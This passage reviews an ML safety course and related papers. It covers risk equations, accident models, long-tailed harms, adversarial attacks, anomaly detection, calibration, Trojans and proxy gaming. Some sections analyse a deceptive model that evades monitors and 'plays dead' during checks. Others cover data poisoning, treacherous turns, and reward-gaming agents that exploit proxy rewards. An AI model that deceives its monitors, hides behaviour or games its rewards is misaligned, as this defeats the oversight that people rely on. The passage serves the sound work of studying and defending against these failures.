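The reviewer would have preferred a simpler equation, in which risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the severity of its consequences. This equation has the advantage of separating causes from effects. Preventive measures reduce the probability, and measures taken afterwards reduce the severity, which takes into account the ability to cope. The reviewer conceded that the course's equation implicitly makes the same distinction, with hazard and exposure relating to causes and vulnerability to effects.

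TU Delft uses probability times consequences as its main definition of risk. *Risk Decomposition*, a section of Hendrycks's later textbook that shares its title with the lecture, starts with the same definition, using the probability of an adverse event and the amount of harm it would cause. If there is enough information, it then breaks risk down further into exposure, vulnerability and ability to cope. For a car crash on an icy road, students first write the two-factor equation, then find a way to reduce each factor in the longer equation, such as putting grit on the road (hazard), driving less in icy weather (exposure) and wearing a seatbelt (vulnerability).

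This teaching order seems better than the course's because it begins with an idea that most people already have. The longer equation is still worth keeping because it shows more of the ways to reduce risk. In the care home, mopping up sooner and sending residents by another route both make a fall less likely, so the shorter equation groups them together, even though they cost different amounts. The shorter equation is even less useful for sorting the areas of AI safety, because robustness, monitoring and much of alignment all work largely by making accidents less likely.

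Neither equation shows what kind of accidents make up the total. A one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected value as 10 certain deaths. TU Delft therefore recommends using the expected value together with a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of harm.

### A model that hides from its monitors

The hardest case for the mapping is a model that deceives the people who monitor it. Such a model is a hazard, so it falls under alignment. But the same deception also makes monitoring less effective, which increases people's exposure to the hazard, so the two factors change together.

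Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents for this kind of behaviour. In one experiment, simple digital organisms evolved to detect when they were being monitored, "playing dead" during the check and behaving differently afterwards. Volkswagen built cars that bypassed emissions monitors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that training on human approval could accidentally reward advanced models for similar deception. Both precedents show that monitoring can select for ways to evade it, though they don't show that AI models will do this.

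Suppose a company's AI models attempt 100 harmful actions a year. In tests, its monitor stops 90 per cent of such actions, so one in 10 gets through, and half of those cause damage. To apply the equation, the company treats the share that gets through as the exposure, multiplies 100 by 1/10 and 1/2, and expects five damaging actions a year.

But the company ran its tests on models that did not try to hide their harmful actions. Suppose 20 of the 100 actions come from a deceptive model, which gets 80 per cent of its harmful actions past the monitor. Then 16 of those 20 get through, along with eight of the other 80. Of these 24 actions, 12 cause damage, more than twice the company's estimate.

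The company then retrains the models that its monitor has caught, and the number of attempts falls from 100 to 50. Because the hazard has halved, the product also halves, from 12 damaging actions to six. But the whole reduction is among the models that don't hide. They now make 30 attempts, of which three get through, while the deceptive model still gets 16 through. Half of these 19 do damage, so the number of damaging actions falls only to 9.5, a reduction of about a fifth.

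Hendrycks and Mazeika partly answer this problem. They write that hazards are "neither isolated nor independent", and their equation applies to one hazard at a time. The company should therefore calculate the risk from the deceptive model separately. Before the retraining, this gives eight damaging actions from the deceptive model and four from the others, for the correct total of 12. The equation still holds, but the research areas do not each correspond to a single factor in it. Research that made the models honest would reduce the number of harmful attempts and also make the remaining ones easier to catch, so alignment would reduce exposure as well as hazard.

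The separate calculation also requires the share of a deceptive model's actions that get past the monitor. The company is unlikely to have this figure, because the monitor's own results don't include successful deceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest estimating such figures by deliberately planting hidden functions in models and checking whether the detectors find them. This would at least reveal a bad detector, but it could overestimate a good one, because a fault that researchers know how to plant may be easier to find than one that a model has learned to conceal.

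## Accident models and rare extreme events

The two remaining lectures in the course's opening block cover how accidents happen and how severe they can be. Accident Models presents four ways of explaining accidents: failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the bow tie, the Swiss cheese model, and the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Black Swans explains why a few extreme events can cause most of the total harm. Unsolved Problems in ML Safety already included a Swiss cheese diagram and a passage on extreme events, but it used them to argue for research, while the course teaches them as methods.

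According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes*, from a 2016 course on system safety, anyone who investigates or prevents accidents relies on a model of how they happen, often without realising it. The model matters because someone who thinks accidents come from broken parts will look for a broken part and may stop after finding one.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers who use FMEA list a system's parts, the ways each part could fail, and the effects of each failure. They then score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the engineers start with the failure with the highest number. The table shows invented scores for two failures in a self-driving car.

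| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt blurs a camera | 4 | 7 | 3 | 84 |
| The car misreads a half-hidden stop sign | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |

The stop sign failure ranks first, even though it is rarer, because it is more dangerous and harder to notice in time. If the engineers add a map of known stop signs so that the car can detect a mismatch, the detection score might fall from 8 to 4 and the risk priority number to 108. FMEA scores detection separately, which the course's risk equation does not do.

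However, the scores are only rankings, so multiplying them can give strange results. A failure with a severity of 10 may be thousands of times worse than one with a severity of 1. Suppose a faulty update could make every car in a fleet ignore stop signs at once. If this failure scores 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 8 for detection, its risk priority number is 80, so the engineers would clean the cameras first.

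FMEA is good at finding single points of failure, parts whose failure alone can bring down the whole system. It is much less useful when every part works as designed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis* notes that any hazard analysis needs an accident model, "even if only in the mind of the analyst", and FMEA's model is component failure. A neural network that games its proxy has no broken component, because it does what its training rewarded. To catch this with FMEA, engineers would have to list the training objective itself as a part that could fail.

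### The bow tie

A bow tie diagram has a hazardous event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left, and its possible consequences on the right. Preventive barriers stand between the threats and the event, and protective barriers between the event and its consequences. *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, a section of Hendrycks's later textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, explains that the barriers on the left reduce the probability of an accident and those on the right reduce its severity. For a fall on a wet floor, mopping is a preventive barrier and hip protectors are a protective one.

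In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the reviewer objected that some of the "recovery measures" on the right of the course's diagram were preventive. The wet-floor alarm, for example, does nothing for someone who has already fallen. Woodside replied that anomaly detection could keep people from using an AI system in dangerous situations. This is also prevention, so the reply supports the reviewer's objection.

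The course's placement can still be correct if the central event comes early enough. If that event is a model starting to behave abnormally, a detector that then shuts the model down limits the consequences, so it belongs on the right. If the event is the damage itself, the same detector belongs on the left. A bow tie for AI is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies the central event.

The reviewer sketched an alternative in which each threat has its own barriers. Developers would guard against unexpected new abilities by screening models for them and by scaling models up gradually. A working off-switch would go on the right side of the diagram. The reviewer thought that an existential risk would have nothing meaningful on that side because nobody could recover. This is true if the central event is the catastrophe, but if it is a model escaping its operators' control, the model might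 do limited damage for some time before it becomes unstoppable.

### The Swiss cheese model

In the Swiss cheese model, each slice of cheese is a safety measure and the holes are its weaknesses. A hazard causes an accident only if it passes through a hole in every slice. The practical advice is to use several imperfect barriers instead of relying on one, which is called defence in depth. The reviewer thought this idea was important and praised the course for including it.

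"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" ends with a Swiss cheese diagram of ML safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to argue that work on all four areas would create layers of protection, though they call the diagram "highly simplified". One simplification is that it shows research areas as barriers, when a method for detecting Trojans, for example, protects nobody until a company uses it.

Treating the layers as independent is a more serious simplification, because extra layers help less when they tend to fail together. Suppose a system has four layers, each of which stops 90 per cent of the hazards that reach it. If the layers fail independently, one hazard in 10,000 gets through. But if a common cause, such as a power cut or a round of cost-cutting, disables all four layers for 1 per cent of hazards, about 101 in 10,000 get through, even though each layer on its own still stops 89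 per cent.

ML systems may well have such common causes. An attacker who can make a model err with a doctored input may also be able to evade the neural network that monitors it, so poor robustness can also make monitoring fail. Extra layers can also introduce new faults. NASA once tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system to protect against software errors. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions, not from the simpler control software.

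### STAMP and the whole system

The course treats FMEA, the bow tie and the Swiss cheese model as linear models, in which a cause leads to an effect and then to an accident, which people can prevent by breaking the chain. This is slightly unfair to the Swiss cheese model. *What is Your Accident Model?*, a chapter of Sidney Dekker's field guide to human error, distinguishes simple chains of events from models based on latent failures, such as bad management decisions that do no harm until much later. The Swiss cheese model is usually grouped with the latent-failure models, although it still has a hazard travelling in a straight line through separate barriers.

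Complex systems often have feedback, so an effect can strengthen its own cause. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and to the turmoil they were creating, wiping out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. An investigator who examined each trading program separately could find nothing broken and still not understand the crash.

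Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP for systems of this kind. It treats safety as an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system and not to any part. Leveson gives the example of a water tank that is made more reliable without necessarily becoming safer. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the water is under much higher pressure and does more damage.

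An analyst using STAMP starts with the safety constraints, the things that must always or never happen. The analyst then identifies the controllers that enforce each constraint, from software and operators up to managers and regulators. Each controller has a process model, a picture of the thing it controls, and accidents often happen because this picture is wrong.

Leveson applies this to American Airlines Flight 965, which crashed in Colombia in 1995. The pilots had clearance to fly towards a navigation point called Rozo, which their paper charts labelled R. One of them entered R in the flight computer and chose the first result, but the computer's list did not include Rozo, and the plane turned and hit a mountain. The accident report blamed the pilots. Leveson argues that the computer's design also contributed, since it used different names from the charts and had stopped showing the intermediate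 points on the route. An investigator looking for a root cause could stop at the pilot's mistake, while one using STAMP would find several remedies, including using the same names in the computer and on the charts.

*System safety engineering* (2014), a blog post about Leveson's work, describes her criticism of the "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which engineers improve safety after each accident. With nuclear weapons or reactors, even one accident may be unacceptable. This is probably part of STAMP's appeal for a course on existential risk. STAMP also appeals because the Center for AI Safety regards neural networks, the organisations that run them and the AI research community as complex systems. STAMP comes last because it addresses the weakness that the course attributes to the other three models.

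The evidence that STAMP works better is less clear than the lecture's order suggests. According to the 2022 post on complex systems, on which the block builds, systems theory has replaced chain-of-events analysis in many industries. A student in the course who later read Leveson's book was more doubtful, noting that the oil and gas industry takes safety very seriously but has not really adopted her methods.

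The reviewer complained instead that the course introduces STAMP but never applies it. The reviewer also struggled to see its relevance to a field that, unlike spaceflight after the loss of the Columbia shuttle, has no large accidents to investigate. Woodside did not reply to this. The first point seems right, although the closing lecture returns to the general idea by warning students against a purely linear view of safety. The second is weaker, because engineers can also use STAMP before anything has gone wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Safety* (2016) describes hazard analysis as "investigating an accident before it occurs" and includes a primer on the STAMP-based version.

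The lecture on Trojans would have been a good place to apply STAMP. For the face-recognition lock, the constraint is that the door opens only to authorised people. The guards trust the lock because it passed its tests, the building's owner trusts the supplier, and the supplier may have trained the model on data that nobody checked. A student would then look for ways to enforce the constraint at each of these levels and to detect the Trojan. Others have since used STAMP in roughly this way. *Engineering a Safer World*, an online post that shares its title with Leveson's book, describes how an example from the book became a starting point for risk modelling at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute.

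Some supporters of the systems approach would go much further than the course. Jeffrey Snover, a Berkman Klein Center fellow who had attended a STAMP workshop at MIT, argues in a blog post that the phrase "AI safety" wrongly treats AI as a system when it is only a component of one (summarized in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). According to a paper summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a well-performing model is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. On this view, most of the course is about improving one component of a system.

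This objection is strong for something like the lock, where a guard at the door could make up for a bad model. It is weaker for a very capable model that pursues its own goals, since such a model may find ways around the people and rules meant to contain it. STAMP also fits organisations better than neural networks, because a company has visible levels of control, while researchers still have no good way to describe most of the levels inside a network, let alone control them.

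### The same ideas in the paper

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" drew a good deal on safety engineering before the course did. Its introduction mentions Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger disaster, as well as examples from aviation. Its monitoring section discusses high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems such as nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control with relatively few catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such organisations may one day operate powerful ML systems.

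Unsolved Problems in ML Safety draws research problems from these ideas. High-reliability organisations need early warnings, so the paper calls for better anomaly detectors. These should raise few false alarms, because staff who hear too many stop responding. They should also help explain where an anomaly came from and whether it is dangerous or just a nuisance. The paper does not explain how to analyse a system the way these organisations do.

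Because the course teaches this material first and as method, students can use it to examine the rest of the course. They can ask which barriers would share a weakness, or what a proposed detector would do in a bow tie. They can also criticise the paper, since its closing diagram is one of the models whose assumptions the lecture questions. At least one participant in the summer programme took up the material in this way, later offering a talk, *Intro to Safety Engineering*, that covered FMEA, STAMP and writing quantitative risk equations at a high school level.

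However, one lecture is not much time to learn a method. MIT's course spent a semester on system safety, with three assignments and a class project that made up 40 per cent of the grade. The ML course has one written assignment and no programming assignment for its hazard block. Most students probably learned the names and main ideas of the models without using any of them on a real system.

The new opening is also in some tension with the paper's prediction that software safety methods would not carry over to ML. In its announcement, the Center acknowledged that it is unclear how closely AI safety resembles particular problems such as making cars, planes or software safer. It defended the block by arguing that the systems view offers general lessons that have worked in many industries, including information security and defence, which face powerful adversaries.

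This is a reasonable answer for a lesson such as "look for common causes of failure", which is useful almost anywhere. It is less convincing for FMEA, which requires a list of parts and the ways they fail, because the paper argued that engineers cannot divide a neural network into such parts. FMEA may still be useful for the cameras, servers and staff around the network.

The emphasis on complex systems seems to have come mainly from Hendrycks. His co-author Jacob Steinhardt later adopted the same perspective for deep learning in *Complex systems are hard to control* and credited Hendrycks as an early proponent. Hendrycks did not keep the course's order in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, where safety engineering is the fourth chapter, after monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety. Students who read the book in order therefore have concrete AI problems in mind when they reach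 the accident models, but they can't use the models from the start.

### Long tails

The Black Swans lecture is about the size of accidents. Some kinds of harm have thin tails, meaning events far larger than average almost never happen. Others have long tails, where such events are rare but common enough to matter. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, another section of the textbook, contrasts shark attacks, which harm very few people at a time, with wildfires, a few of which can destroy more forest than all the others combined.

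The Pareto distribution is a standard example of a long tail. If the smallest accident causes an amount of harm m, the probability that an accident causes more than x is:

P(harm > x) = (m / x)^α

A lower α means a longer tail. As long as α is above 1, the largest fraction p of accidents causes this share of the total harm:

Share = p^(1 − 1/α)

If α is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so the largest 1 per cent of accidents cause 0.01^0.2, or about 40 per cent, of all the harm. Under an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, their share is p × (1 − ln p), or less than 6 per cent.

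| Largest accidents | Share of harm, Pareto (α = 1.25) | Share of harm, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 63% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 1% |

A safety team that prevented the smallest 90 per cent of accidents would remove 67 per cent of the harm in the exponential case but only 37 per cent in the Pareto case. Past records would also mislead the team, because a record of 100 accidents has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none of the largest 1 in 1,000, which cause a quarter of the harm in the Pareto case.

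Long tails often come from multiplicative processes, in which each step multiplies the result of the last. Suppose a fault starts with one unit of damage and passes through ten stages, with an even chance of spreading at each. If each spread adds two units, the average final damage is 11 units and the worst case, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, is 21. If each spread triples the damage instead, the average is 1,024 units and the worst case, with the same probability, is 59,049, or about 58 times the average. Feedback loops like the one in the Flash Crash can multiply damage this way.

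"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" covers this subject under robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues expect future ML systems to operate in larger and more connected environments with more feedback loops, and so to face more extreme events. They want models to be better than people at handling them, since the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly even large groups of people can cope. The course keeps a lecture on making models withstand rare events in its robustness section, but moves the statistics of such events to the opening block, where they apply to every kind of risk, including risks the model itself creates.

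Fixing problems as they appear may not be enough, for a statistical reason. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical insurance company whose expected losses are infinite because of rare, enormous fires. The common small fires have different causes from the big ones, so the company can eliminate 95 per cent of fires and still have infinite expected losses. It may even be worse off, because the small fires were useful warnings.

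A black swan is an event nobody foresaw, which is not quite the same as a long tail. Downey (2023), in *Taming Black Swans*, finds long-tailed distributions in data on earthquakes, asteroids and stock market crashes, and presents statistical tools for better predicting rare events. These tools need a record of past events. For a kind of disaster that has never happened, the textbook's advice is to prepare general capabilities for responding, since nobody can plan the response in detail.

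The claim that harm from AI has a long tail is therefore partly an assumption. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows mathematically how small random changes in a system near a critical threshold could produce a long tail under certain conditions, but this is not a measurement. The Flash Crash is better evidence that automated systems can produce extreme events, although one crash is not enough to estimate α.

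The Intro to ML Safety course treats an existential catastrophe as a sufficiently extreme event in a long tail. This makes sense if the catastrophe would result from the same processes as smaller accidents, only on a larger scale. But a deceptive model that waits until it can take control might cause no small accidents beforehand. In that case, even a complete record of minor AI failures would be a poor basis for estimating the risk.

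## Robustness and monitoring

The definitions of robustness and monitoring changed less between the paper and the course than those of the other two areas. Their contents changed more. The course teaches adversarial attacks before rare events, gives transparency its own lecture, and moves proxy gaming from alignment to monitoring. The last change needs the most justification, because proxy gaming starts with a badly chosen goal, and alignment is the area that deals with goals.

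### Adversarial attacks

In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input so that a model makes a mistake. Suppose a simple classifier takes pictures of 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and labels the picture a stop sign if the total is above zero. For one picture of a stop sign, the total is 0.5. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, too little for a person to notice. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the total by only 0.002, but together they lower it by 2, to −1.5, so the classifier no longer labels the picture a stop sign.

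In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the attacker has to recalculate it along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which the course's *Schedule* lists under adversarial robustness, does this in small steps:

x_next = clip( x + α × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

Here x is the current picture, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and its gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by α in that direction, then clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. This clipping is the "projection" in the name. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.005, each step lowers the simple classifier's total by 0.5, and the pixels reach the limit after four steps.

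Adversarial training turns the attack into practice for the model. Developers look for the weights that give the lowest loss on the worst inputs an attacker could make:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In each round of adversarial training, researchers run projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a harmful change δ to each picture, then adjust the weights so that the network still gives the right label. This makes training slower, since every adjustment needs several attack steps first. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and in 2022 Hendrycks described the drop for image classifiers as dramatic.

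A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better one might succeed. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed. For the simple classifier, changing each pixel by at most c lowers the total by at most 100c, so no change of less than 0.005 per pixel can bring the total from 0.5 down to zero. The exact worst case for a large neural network usually takes too much computation to find. Researchers instead calculate an upper bound on how far the output could move, so the certificate may cover a smaller range of changes than the network can withstand.

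The Center for AI Safety hoped that certificates might one day guarantee that a model will not take a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it can get away with acting against people. Such a guarantee would go far beyond a proof about pixels, which covers inputs within a stated distance of a known example. Nobody has a list of the situations in which a model might turn against people.

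Hendrycks and colleagues warned researchers not to concentrate too much on small, invisible changes to inputs. A malicious program only has to get past the detector, whether or not it resembles a harmless one, and someone trying to fool a copyright filter can rotate the picture. They also suggested defences that most research ignored, such as comparing the views from a car's cameras to detect a doctored image. The course covers some of these broader problems, including unforeseen attacks, attacks on text, and attacks by people who can query a model but not see inside it.

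### Unusual conditions

The lecture on black swan robustness covers difficult conditions that arise without an attacker. It includes stress tests, in which developers run a model on rare or extreme cases, real or simulated, to find where it fails. The average result on an ordinary test can hide failures on these cases. Suppose one road sign in 200 is unusual, and a model misreads 40 per cent of the unusual signs but only one in 1,000 of the others. Its overall error rate is only 0.3 per cent, but two-thirds of its errors are on the unusual signs.

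Either order of the two topics is defensible. In a comment on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks described robustness to rare events as a simpler problem on the way to adversarial robustness, so the paper goes from the easier problem to the harder one. The course begins with adversarial robustness, which has the clearer technique. Once students know how to search for a harmful change to a picture, they can apply the same idea to a harmful change in conditions, and the black swan lecture covers "adversarial distribution shifts".

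This may be why the reviewer in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* could hardly tell the two lectures apart, since both seemed to be mainly about adversarial training. The reviewer also noticed that the black swan lecture contained no especially extreme conditions, and that none of its examples had worse consequences than the others. Woodside did not answer this complaint. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial defence in the paper, suggesting that the two topics might merge because a system that withstands the worst an adversary can do may also withstand bad luck. But adversarial training prepares a model only for the kinds of change its developers thought of, which by definition excludes black swans, so the lecture's methods cover less than its title suggests.

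The reviewer also complained that many of the examples were about image classifiers, and doubted that rotating pictures to make a classifier more reliable would help align a much more powerful AI. Woodside agreed, but replied that such techniques can give insight into what general robustness would require.

Hendrycks gives a better reason for studying robustness on images in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*. Pixel brightness varies continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient, which makes attacks on images very strong. Text consists of separate words, and attacks on it were weaker at the time. Hendrycks argues that researchers learning to resist a powerful optimiser should practise on the strongest one available. The same post concedes that little knowledge seemed to pass between research on images and research on text, which weakens the argument considerably.

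Unsolved Problems in ML Safety recommends going beyond classification. It describes an automated assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but books one to the wrong city, and it suggests simulated worlds in which random shocks permanently change later events. A course built around such examples would have answered the reviewer, but it would have needed experiments that hardly existed in 2022.

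### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection has the same name in the paper and the course, and it is the first monitoring topic in both. A common baseline uses the classifier's confidence. If the most likely label has a probability of 98 per cent, the input is probably familiar, but if the probability is 30 per cent, the detector flags the input for a person to check. This method can fail because networks can be confident about nonsense. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably flag previously unseen random noise.

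Another method in the lecture, outlier exposure, trains the network to be unsure about a collection of unusual inputs. The reviewer in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* thought this would help only where developers already knew what counted as unusual. Woodside replied that a detector trained on one set of outliers can also catch outliers outside that set. He is right, but how well the detector does this depends on how much the new outliers differ from those it was trained on.

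The lecture also teaches students how to measure a detector's performance. The most common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a random anomaly a higher score than a random normal input, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. Another measure, FPR95, is the share of normal inputs that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of anomalies. When anomalies are rare, even a detector with a good FPR95 can produce mostly false alarms. With an FPR95 of 5 per cent and 10 anomalies among 10,000 inputs, operators get nine or ten real alarms and about 500 false ones. The paper's warning about alarm fatigue applies to such a detector, even though the detector would look strong in a research article.

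### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration became "interpretable uncertainty", a broader title that also covers confidence intervals and predictions with conditions stated in words. Hendrycks compares a model's stated confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. If operators learn that the dials are wrong, they stop looking at them and miss the warnings.

The lecture introduces the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten, and a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain every day. The forecaster's score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. The table compares this forecaster with two others. The calibration error is the typical gap between the forecast probability and how often it then rains.

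| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 70% every day | 0 | 0.21 |
| Overconfident | 90% every day | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Sharp | 100% on four days (all wet), 50% on six days (three wet) | 0 | 0.15 |

The vague and sharp forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but the sharp one knows more about the weather and gets a better Brier score. Hendrycks therefore advises safety researchers not to use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration, since they could improve it just by making the model more accurate in general.

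This also answers the reviewer, who doubted that calibration had much to do with safety because better forecasts make a model more powerful. Turning the overconfident forecaster into the vague one makes the forecasts more trustworthy without adding any knowledge of the weather. However, the vague forecaster doesn't help someone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A person supervising a model has the same problem, because they need the model's confidence to vary from case to case to decide when to overrule it. The advice helps keep safety research separate from capability research, but it leaves out part of what the supervisor needs.

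### Trojans and treacherous turns

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" discusses backdoors, which the course calls Trojans. An attacker makes an adversarial example after a model is trained, but plants a Trojan during training, often by poisoning the data. As developers collect more of their data from the open internet, an attacker may only need to upload a few doctored pictures, pieces of code or sentences. A Trojan can also spread, because many developers build on the same few large models.

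The course gives a reason for studying Trojans that the paper does not state, though at least one of the paper's writers already had it in mind. The Center said it was interested in Trojans mainly because the research might produce methods for detecting treacherous turns. In his Alignment Newsletter comment, written while the fourth area was still called external safety, Hendrycks had described work on backdoors as potentially useful because it is about detecting hidden, sudden changes in behaviour. He also explained that the paper had kept existential risk implicit so as not to put off academic readers.

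*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* questioned the connection between data poisoning and deception. A model that deceives people for its own ends would need a goal that lasts through training, some understanding that its developers are selecting for a different goal, and an expectation that the threat of correction will pass. Data poisoning involves none of these. Woodside replied that poisoning is one way to make a model do a particular thing in one very particular situation, which is perhaps similar to a treacherous turn, so detecting one might help detect the other.

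Trojans resemble a treacherous turn in that the behaviour is normal almost everywhere and harmful in a few cases. This makes them good practice material, since the researcher who planted one can check whether a detector finds it. But a detector that finds planted Trojans might still miss a treacherous turn that nobody planted. Hendrycks lists this criticism himself, adding that most Trojans at the time just made a classifier give the wrong label, whereas real hidden behaviour might be more complex.

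### Transparency

The paper has no entry on transparency. Hendrycks explained in the same newsletter comment that the paper picked out narrower problems that were more tractable and more neglected, such as honesty and hidden abilities, instead of calling broadly for interpretability. The course does give transparency a lecture, and it moves honesty to alignment.

The lecture covers saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answer, and feature visualisations, which are artificial pictures that strongly activate one part of a network. It also covers ProtoPNet, an image classifier that explains its label for a picture by showing which typical examples the picture's parts resemble. The reviewer was glad that the lecture warned about "fun-to-look-at visualizations" that explain little about how a model makes its predictions.

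Hendrycks remained unenthusiastic about transparency research. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* gives it the top grade for importance but the bottom grade for both neglectedness and tractability, and dismisses nearly all work on saliency maps as bad. The post's list of criticisms is longer for transparency than for any other problem. The field had no agreed measure of progress, and its tools had failed the obvious test of finding a function that someone else had hidden in a network. One criticism, which applies Leveson's systems thinking to neural networks, is that a researcher who studies the parts one at a time may miss what they do together. Another is that anyone who cares about Trojans or deception could instead work on detecting them directly.

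These are good reasons not to make transparency a research priority, but weaker reasons to leave it out of a course. Students would encounter saliency maps anyway, and the alignment assignment requires tools of this kind. The lecture seems to be a critical introduction to a popular field.

### How proxy gaming moved

In 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" classified proxy gaming as an alignment problem, but it already called advances in robustness and monitoring "key" to the solution. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated proxy gaming with a story about colonial Delhi, where the governor paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats instead of finishing the race.

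The fourth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter still put research on proxy gaming under "Alignment". But in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks wrote that proxy gaming was "not clearly an area in its own right". It looked to him like adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of emergent abilities, applied to agents that make a series of decisions. He said a separate area might emerge later.

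In August 2022 proxy gaming reappeared in the monitoring lecture Detecting Emergent Behavior, which replaced the paper's entry on emergent hazardous capabilities. Proxy gaming fits better under "behavior" than "capabilities" because it is something a model does rather than something it can do. Examples of emergent capabilities include GPT-3, a large language model, which became able to do arithmetic as it grew, without being specifically taught it, and an image generator whose pictures greatly improved when users added "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted large research groups to scan new models for dangerous abilities of this kind. The lecture also covered self-preservation and similar side effects of pursuing a goal, which the paper also discussed under alignment.

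Nobody explained the move at the time, but a method had been available to teach since January 2022, when researchers framed proxy gaming as an anomaly detection problem and published a set of test cases.

### Comparing a suspect policy with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, diabetes treatment, and an Atari game. (Steinhardt also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The agents learned from nine proxy rewards, each slightly different from the true reward. Some gave the wrong weight to one aim, some replaced an aim with a related one, and one measured traffic in only part of the road network.

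Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their neural networks. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents got better at earning the proxy reward. In four of these cases the fall was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

In one traffic case, the true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to let a car merge smoothly onto the highway. Large networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped car never arrived. Observing only small networks would have given little warning of this behavior.

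For such cases, Pan and colleagues propose a detector that does not need the true reward. It needs a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best. The suspect agent drives, and at regular intervals the detector compares its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. One measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities P and Q is the Hellinger distance, in the form they use:

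H(P, Q) = ½ × Σ (√P − √Q)²

Suppose the only actions are merge and wait, and the trusted policy merges with probability 0.9. The distance is about 0.01 if the suspect policy merges with probability 0.8, but 0.4 if it merges with probability 0.1, which is grounds for flagging it. Pan and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from the average of P and Q plus half that of Q from the same average. To score a whole drive, they took either the mean or the range of the distances.

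They tested the detectors on 74 policies. One of the researchers had labelled 38 of these as problematic, based on the true reward. The table gives the AUROC for three detectors.

| Proxy reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, part of the road only | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
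| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did well on some tasks but hardly better than guessing on at least one. The tests were also small. The COVID test had six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which gives only 42 pairs to compare, so a score of 88.1 per cent means that the detector ranked 37 pairs correctly. Pan and colleagues presented the detectors as first attempts at a new problem.

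A more basic limit is that the detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not whether it is harmful, so a much better policy would also set off the alarm. Pan and colleagues also point out that if developers train an agent to avoid the alarm, the agent may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as well as the reward's, so the detector needs adversarial robustness.

### Whether gaming is only a badly specified goal

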